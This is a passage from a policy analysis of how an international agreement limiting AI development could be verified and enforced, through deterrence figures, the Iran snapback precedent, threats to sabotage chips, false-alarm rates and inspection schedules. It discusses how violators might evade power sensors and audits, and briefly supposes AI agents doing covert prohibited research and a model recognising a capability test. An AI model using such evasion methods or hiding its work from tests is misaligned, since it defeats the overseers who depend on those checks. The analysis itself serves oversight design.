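| 56 days | 61% | 93% | almost 100% |
| 28 days | 0% | 40% | almost 100% |
| 14 days | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These figures, which are the values of q in the deterrence model, assume that every audit or alert recognizes the violation, which is optimistic for small projects. When the gain is 100, monthly audits would deter a violator with a 56-day breakout, although they aren't guaranteed to stop it. Two-week audits would deter a violator with a 28-day breakout if late penalties had a 30% chance of working, and would be borderline if late penalties had no chance of working. When the gain is 1,000, only the alerts would deter a violator with a 28-day breakout.

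At 14 days, the response alone uses up all the available time, so even instant detection and confirmation would not help. Deterrence would then depend entirely on late penalties, which would need at least a two-thirds chance of working even with the smaller gain. States with continuous alerts could instead stop the violation by responding in less than 12 days.

Fourteen days is realistic for a government that wants to stop one of its own companies. OpenAI, which controlled the machines, took six days after the July 19 alert to stop all training and use of its main model. If the host government supports the violation, other states must pressure it to act, and experience in arms control suggests that takes much longer.

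### Iklé's question

Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection deters only violators who fear that the consequences will outweigh their gains. He examined those consequences in his 1961 essay "After Detection—What?" Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* that Iklé warned a government would not be deterred if it thought it could "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

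Iklé distinguished between restoring the balance and punishing the violator. States restore the balance by resuming the activity they had given up, which puts everyone roughly where they would have been without the treaty. If states do only this, P is zero in the deterrence model. Iklé summed up the violator's attitude as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because it gains if others don't catch it and loses nothing if they do.

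If a country breached an AI agreement, the most obvious response would be for other countries to resume their own research. Iklé's argument implies that this threat would be a weak deterrent. If the breach were discovered late, resuming research might not even restore the balance, because the violator would keep its lead.

Iklé wrote that to punish a violator, the injured states must be ready to spend more on defense and risk a faster arms race. This is an awkward threat for states that limited AI research because they feared a race, and a violator may doubt that they would carry it out.

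Iklé expected economic and political sanctions to work better against cautious governments than adventurous ones. He also doubted that sanctions would last, because the injured country may care more about other policies and because the public forgets.

Roberts found some improvements over the following forty years, as many treaties had acquired permanent bodies to handle disputes and governments had learned to target sanctions more precisely. But agreeing on the evidence had become harder. In the 1980s, many American allies did not believe the US claim that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. Roberts adds that other countries may find it more convenient to argue about evidence than to act on it, and that countries a violation does not threaten take little interest in enforcement.

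A power sensor's alert may reach a minister within hours, but a rival government can easily dismiss it as a faulty reading. A thorough audit that reruns the computation on jointly supplied computers takes longer but leaves less room for dispute. An agreement could use both, with the alert justifying a temporary pause and the audit justifying a penalty.

### The clock in the Iran deal

The 2015 Iran deal set deadlines totaling 24 days for resolving disputes over access to undeclared sites, according to *Verification Under the Iran Deal* by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. After inspectors requested access, they and Iran had 14 days to agree on terms. If they failed, a commission of the deal's parties had seven days to decide, and Iran then had three days to comply. The Bipartisan Policy Center contrasts these deadlines with the "anytime/anywhere" inspections that earlier descriptions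 of the deal had suggested. The Wisconsin Project's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* explains that Iran, China and Russia could not block a decision without the support of a Western country.

As a letter in The Washington Times (2015) pointed out, the 24 days began only after inspectors had explained their concerns, asked Iran for clarification and judged the answer, and these steps had no deadline.

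A 24-day delay matters less for uranium than for AI data centers, because uranium can leave traces that inspectors find years later. The owner of an undeclared data center could use the time to delete files and move the chips. At a declared site, inspectors could at least use hash commitments to tell that records were missing.

If Iran still refused access, another country in the deal could bring back UN sanctions through the snapback clause in the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015). That country would notify the Council of a serious breach, and the old sanctions would return automatically unless the Council passed a resolution within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia or China therefore could not protect Iran with a veto.

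The access dispute and the snapback together would have taken at least 54 days. In a 56-day breakout, that would leave at most two days for detection and everything else. Sanctions also begin to hurt only on the day they return, and they would not physically stop any chips.

The 2025 snapback of UN sanctions on Iran followed its formal schedule exactly. France, Germany and Britain notified the Security Council on August 28. On September 19, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep the sanctions lifted (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). The sanctions returned on the evening of September 27, New York time. They include an arms embargo, a ban on uranium enrichment and an asset freeze (RFE/RL, 2025).

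Deciding to use the clause took much longer. According to the *E3 joint statement on Iran* (German Federal Foreign Office, 2025), Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and the three governments opened a formal dispute in January 2020. They negotiated through 2020 and 2021, Iran rejected two offers in 2022, and they offered to extend the deadline in July 2025. When they finally used the clause, it was less than two months from expiring, and Iran had 48 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed.

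| Procedure | Formal deadline | What the deadline left out |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a suspected site in Iran | 24 days | Asking for and judging an explanation, with no time limit |
| Return of UN sanctions | 30 days | More than five and a half years between the formal dispute and the notification |

One reason to hesitate was that the penalty could end the inspections. The resolution records Iran's warning that it would stop complying if sanctions returned. Davenport reports that when sanctions returned, Iran said it would suspend a new arrangement with the IAEA. The right to use the clause was also open to dispute. When the United States tried to trigger it in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, thirteen Council members rejected the attempt as invalid, according to a statement quoted in Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions*.

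A delay like Iran's also occurred with a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, a case included in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*. American satellites spotted the radar in 1983, but the Soviet government did not admit until 1989 that the radar violated a missile defense treaty.

Drafters of an AI agreement could copy the useful part of the Iran nuclear deal's snapback mechanism by making the penalty automatic unless the parties vote to stop it. The countdown to the penalty could begin when inspectors report a violation, so that no government has to decide when to trigger it. The experience with Iran suggests adding smaller penalties too, because states may hesitate for years to use a penalty that could end the whole agreement.

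*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same limits on chip clusters and large training runs as the MIRI draft, but a much faster procedure for suspected violations. It is published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues against building superintelligence. A country accused of a violation would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. It would also have to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours of their request. But a majority of a 15-member council would have to approve the inspection first, and the draft sets no deadline for that vote.

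### Threatening the hardware

States that can't rely on sanctions to work in time could threaten to disable the chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state seeking dominance through AI should expect rivals to sabotage its project, first with covert interference and cyberattacks and then, if necessary, with physical attacks on data centers. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

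The *If Anyone Builds It* draft would put such a threat in a treaty. If there were credible evidence that anyone was building superintelligence, a party could sabotage the project, seize the chips or destroy them by military force. The draft calls this a last resort, to follow sanctions and an appeal to the UN, but waives those steps in emergencies.

Such threats could change the result for the shortest breakout time. If an alert arrives at once, confirmation takes two days, and a prepared cyberattack takes three, the violation would end on day 5, well before a 14-day breakout. But an attack on the chips would come too late if the violator had already copied its model elsewhere, and it would not erase a training method that researchers had memorized.

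Plan A includes a form of deterrence called mutually assured compute destruction. Each country's newest chips would be within the other's reach, so either could destroy the other's computing hardware if it accepted losing its own. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique of the plan, doubts that this would work as nuclear deterrence does. Radar can detect missiles after launch, and each side knows the other has radar. Warning of a dangerous AI project might instead come from experts who often disagree, which makes it harder to predict whether anyone would act.

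The critique also argues that a country might use the threat for other purposes. If China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China could gain by triggering the destruction of both sides' hardware. An unstable leader might trigger it for no good reason. Governments that foresaw this might refuse to sign. The plan has no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point, apart from bargaining and threats between the two presidents.

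One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. The author also argued that open research combined with the mutual threat would improve on the present situation, even if countries had to handle each dispute as it came. This is a fair argument for preferring the plan to no agreement, but it doesn't answer the objection about timing, because leaders who must improvise each response will probably take longer than two weeks.

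The doubts about resolve matter more when the prize is large. If a violator thinks there is a 50% chance (q) that its rival would attack in time and succeed, that would be enough to deter it when the gain is 100, where the minimum needed is 40% or less, but not when the gain is 1,000, where the minimum is about 87%. A rival that expected permanent defeat would have a stronger reason to attack, so its threat might also become more credible as the prize grew. But the rival would have to recognize the danger in time, and a violator could try to keep the evidence ambiguous for a few weeks.

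Acting quickly also makes a mistaken attack more likely. If inspectors took 14 days to confirm the alert instead of two, the cyberattack would end the violation on day 17, too late to stop a 14-day breakout. States would therefore have to decide after only two days of investigation. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff misjudged a correct alert about their own company's agents. A foreign government would know less and might make the opposite mistake, acting on a false alert and attacking a data center that was complying with the agreement.

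Reversible steps would reduce this risk. The parties could agree in advance that certain alerts trigger a pause of several days on the chips involved, while inspectors monitor the power supply. An honest company would lose some income and then resume work. States could accept a pause on much weaker evidence than they would need for an attack, and order it before confirmation was complete. A government determined to break the agreement might refuse the pause, but its refusal would be clearer evidence of a violation than the original alert.

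## What faster checking costs, and which signals can be checked quickly

A short pause is a mild response to an alert only if alerts are rare. In a large data center they would be common, because even an accurate monitor wrongly flags many jobs when it checks an enormous number of honest ones.

### A hundred false alarms a day

Suppose a data center runs 100,000 jobs a day and an automatic monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them. That makes 100 false alarms a day, or 36,500 a year. If the company commits one violation that year and the monitor flags it, any given alarm has about a 1 in 36,500 chance of being the real one.

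An error rate of 0.1% may be optimistic. Kimpson's power monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but 100,000 chips that behaved the same way would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day.

Hiring people to investigate 100 alarms a day would be affordable. If each alarm took two hours, 25 reviewers would have to be on duty every day, so the staff would number about 35. The work would require experts. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the pay of international weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year and that of senior engineers at leading AI developers at $500,000 to $3 million. At $500,000 each, the reviewers would cost $17.5 million a year, which is little compared with the cost of the data center. The bigger risk is that reviewers who have dismissed several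 thousand false alarms will also dismiss a real one.

A second check removes most false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the invented example below, inspectors rerun every flagged job, and 1% of the honest ones fail the rerun by accident. People then review the failures and wrongly uphold 5% of the honest ones. Each stage recognizes 95% of the real violations that reach it.

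| Checks | False alarms left per year | Chance of catching the violation | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitor | 36,500 | 95% | Minutes |
| Monitor and rerun | 365 | 90% | 1 day |
| Monitor, rerun and human review | 18 | 86% | 5 more days |

The extra stages take six days in total. If the response takes another 14 days, the violation would end on day 20, soon enough to stop a breakout that takes 28 days. But even after three checks, only about one in 22 of the cases that reach governments would be real violations.

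In practice, different checks would also make some of the same mistakes. A power sensor would detect training during a permitted safety experiment that trains a small model, and a rerun would confirm that it is training. Inspectors could wait for several alarms from the same account, since a prohibited project would run many jobs. That would filter out random false alarms, but an honest team with unusual work would still set off the monitor every day.

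*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a similar problem in the nuclear negotiations of 1963. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground nuclear test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted the right to inspect seven times a year. The Soviet Union offered three. Both numbers reflected how much doubt each government was willing to accept, not a technical expert's judgment. The treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. An AI agreement with seven inspections a year could not follow up all 18 cases in the table.

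### How long a research secret keeps its value

Live data can also be more useful to a rival than old data, because the rival can act on it while it is still accurate. Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, warns that even a series of simple attestations could show a rival the timing of a laboratory's experiments. Records of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is.

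Delay protects a secret only if the secret loses value in the meantime. Scher suggests that what the open-source community knows is perhaps several months behind the frontier. Suppose, then, that a research idea loses half its value with every 26 weeks of ordinary progress, as other people find it or something better. At an acceleration multiplier of m, the share of its value left after t weeks is

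**2^(−m × t ÷ 26).**

| Multiplier | Value left after 14 days | After 30 days | After 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 89% | 71% |
| 1.9 | 90% | 80% | 52% |
| 10 | 59% | 32% | 3% |
| 30 | 20% | 3% | almost none |

Delaying audits protects research ideas better at higher multipliers, but it also becomes riskier. At a multiplier of 1.9, METR's figure for Anthropic, an idea would keep four-fifths of its value after a 30-day delay, so monthly audits would do little to protect it. At a multiplier of ten, it would lose two-thirds of its value over the same period, but a month could also be long enough for a violator to reach breakout.

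The formula assumes that the rival's research moves as fast as the owner's. If the owner's research has accelerated and the rival's hasn't, the owner's ideas stay useful to the rival for longer. Monitoring could also reveal other secrets that might stay useful for years, such as which buildings are used for military work or where a country's computing has bottlenecks.

Limiting the information that leaves the building seems to protect secrets better than delaying its release. A sensor that can send only "normal" or "alert" reveals less in real time than a complete log does a month later. Lawfare describes a more ambitious option called privacy-preserving computation. One country runs agreed software on its private data and shows the other only the result, along with proof that it used the right software and data. For leading models, such proofs are still too slow for real-time use.

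### When a false alarm triggers a response

On September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Ground radars could have confirmed the launches, but only several minutes later. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles and reported a false alarm. The radars later detected no missiles. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for missile launches.

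An automatic response would have prevented Petrov from using his judgment. He had minutes to decide, whereas the states in an AI agreement would probably have days, so they would have much less reason to automate drastic responses.

Even a small chance of overreacting adds up. Suppose that each of the 18 false cases a year has a 1% chance of leading to an attack on a data center. The chance of at least one mistaken attack within a year is then

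**1 − 0.99¹⁸ ≈ 17%.**

If governments skipped the human review and acted on all 365 cases, it would be 97%.

Milder automatic responses could still cause the agreement to fail. A country whose companies had to stop work 18 times a year for no good reason might suspect that its rival was using the alerts to slow it down. It could retaliate by challenging the rival's jobs, or leave the agreement.

The two sides would also need a way to reach each other. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not get through to their Chinese counterparts (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok that designated contacts and an agreed way to classify incidents would help both sides clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.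 The AI incident channel the two countries agreed on in September 2026 could provide both. But by mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

### Why better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley argues that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Suppose inspectors get better software for analyzing power readings. They can now detect smaller violations but also infer more about permitted research. The monitored country then hands over less data, especially since future software might extract even more from stored readings. Doubts about its compliance grow, and opponents of the agreement in the other country cite them to demand stricter proof, which requires more access and renews the fear of spying.

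How badly this affects an agreement depends on what inspectors must examine. Missile silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to distinguish from civilian buildings. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors have to enter the facility, where they may see commercial secrets. Daley places AI data centers between the two. They are easy to spot from outside, but the same chips may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the military.

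Opponents of a nuclear test ban pointed out that a bomb set off in a large underground cavity causes weaker tremors. This was true, but its practical importance depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and each side emphasized the assumptions that suited it. Opponents of an AI agreement could likewise cite every conceivable way to fool a power sensor, even if its practical importance is uncertain.

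Daley still wants fast checks, including attestation during training and a rapid procedure for challenging suspicious activity. If inspectors detect a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the model, Daley writes, the system "provides information, not a warning". To limit the spying, Daley proposes that the monitoring system separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and that the monitored country be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. Daley concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

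Supporters of whole-lab inspection reply that determined governments can steal most of these secrets anyway. Scher also doubts that companies' security could withstand a well-resourced state, and notes that secrets about algorithms are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to guard. According to Lim and Kok, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, in September 2026 of copying American models by collecting their output. China called the accusation groundless.

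The reply is weaker for information about hardware than for research ideas, because the output of a public model does not reveal where a country runs its military AI or how quickly it could redirect its chips.

### What Washington and Beijing might accept

In a paper on US-China verification published on November 24, 2026, Shih and colleagues propose turning broad goals into concrete claims that the other side can check. They describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Resident inspectors, hash commitments and monitored networks would presumably be examples. The researchers do not predict that either government would accept any particular method. They expect that finding arrangements both sides accept will take more research and testing, as well as discussions with officials and industry.

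The two governments have so far agreed to much less. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). But President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China has objected to measures that could keep it from catching up. Under the planned channel, each government would decide for itself when to warn the other, which is a much smaller concession than letting a rival's instruments send the warning.

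Sealed records may be easier to accept. *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an essay by Dong published by Tsinghua University, supports tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did, as well as cryptographic proofs that reveal nothing about a model's weights or data. An agreement based on delayed audit would need much the same records. The essay is a scholar's opinion, not Chinese policy.

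Rivals have also monitored each other continuously before. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Both sides could watch the gates constantly without having free access to the workshops. Some ambiguity remained, because the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* notes.

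Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected each other. The US and China might therefore find it easier to introduce live sensors through a neutral organization.

### Which signals can be checked within minutes

Signals that can be checked faster usually reveal less about why someone used the chips. The table gives rough estimates of checking times because nobody has measured them across a full-size data center.

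| Signal | Time to a useful answer | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Missing signature | Minutes | Whether a device failed or someone disabled it |
| Power use | Minutes | Whether an unusual pattern comes from permitted work |
| Traffic volume | Minutes | What the data contains |
| Type of workload | Hours or days | Why the owner ran it |
| Purpose of the research | Days or weeks | How much the result will improve AI |

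Numerical limits make the fast signals more useful. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests limiting the data rate between groups of perhaps 128 chips to what is needed to carry customers' text. A meter could then detect excess traffic without reading its contents.

A sensor may detect signs of training within seconds, but confirming what a job was takes longer. Scher and Thiergart think that classifying work by power use alone would probably be difficult if a state were trying to hide it. It might be feasible if inspectors could temporarily read the code, which would give them correctly labeled examples for comparison. Otherwise they would have to rerun part of the work.

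Inspectors can learn little about a computation's purpose from its power use and network traffic, so Scher doubts that they could enforce most realistic definitions of forbidden research by classifying what chips do. Inspectors would have to review plans, code and records, and interview the people involved.

Software could speed up part of this review, as in whole-lab inspection. In Scher's version, inspectors might see only the software's findings, such as the presence of a new training method, not the code itself. They would still need to confirm that the software had checked all the code and that nobody had tricked it.

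Another of Scher's proposals is to do the slow review before the work begins. Companies would register their research plans, and inspectors would judge the purpose of each one. Once an experiment started, inspectors would only have to check that it matched an approved plan. An unregistered experiment would be a violation whatever its purpose, and registration is much easier to check than purpose. The weak point is the initial judgment, because it is hard to predict where research will lead.

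### A mixed schedule

These differences suggest checking each signal at its own speed. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring as the first layer, followed by on-site inspections of anything unusual. They want some inspections to start automatically because governments are often reluctant to accuse each other. The treaty banning chemical weapons, for example, lets any member demand an inspection at short notice, but according to Scher no member has ever done so. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave open how sensitive the automatic triggers should be. Given the number of false alarms, the first response would have to be mild. One possible schedule is:

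| When | What inspectors check | What a problem leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Continuously | Missing signatures, power use, traffic volume | The owner preserves all records and explains within hours |
| Within two days | Reruns of flagged jobs and a random sample of others | A short pause on the chips involved |
| Every two weeks | A random sample of plans, code and agents' records | A formal finding and possible penalties |
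| On suspicion | Undeclared sites, interviews, whistleblowers' reports | An inspection at short notice |

The live layer would carry only simple measurements. Inspectors would read the more revealing material later, inside the owner's building.

Under this schedule, if the company's two thousand secret agents trained models on chips declared for customers, an alarm would come within minutes and a rerun within two days. If the agents only planned experiments and wrote code with an approved model, power and traffic would look normal. The first real chance to notice them would be the next two-week audit, so the response could come as late as day 35, in time for a 56-day breakout but not for a 28-day one.

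Small experiments would take longer to find. A project on eight chips in a large data center would run for about two months on average before a sampled audit caught it. Research with a disguised purpose could last longer still, because inspectors might read the right records and accept the company's explanation. Scher suggests testing models for unexplained gains in capability. These tests could eventually expose the deception, but only if the company submitted its best model and the model did not recognize the test.

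The schedule would do the least about covert projects. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) relies on a single analysis to show that outsiders could detect a hidden facility with computing power equal to 10,000 H100s, and it does not establish how much smaller a facility they could find. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites of about 5,000 chips could work together on a large training run. Plan A's covert project of 500,000 H100-equivalents could therefore be spread across a hundred such sites.

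Each site would need electricity, builders and staff, and any of these workers might talk. States worried mainly about covert projects might gain more from encouraging workers to report them than from faster alarms. Scher points to the US financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers who would have to flee their country, and to their families.
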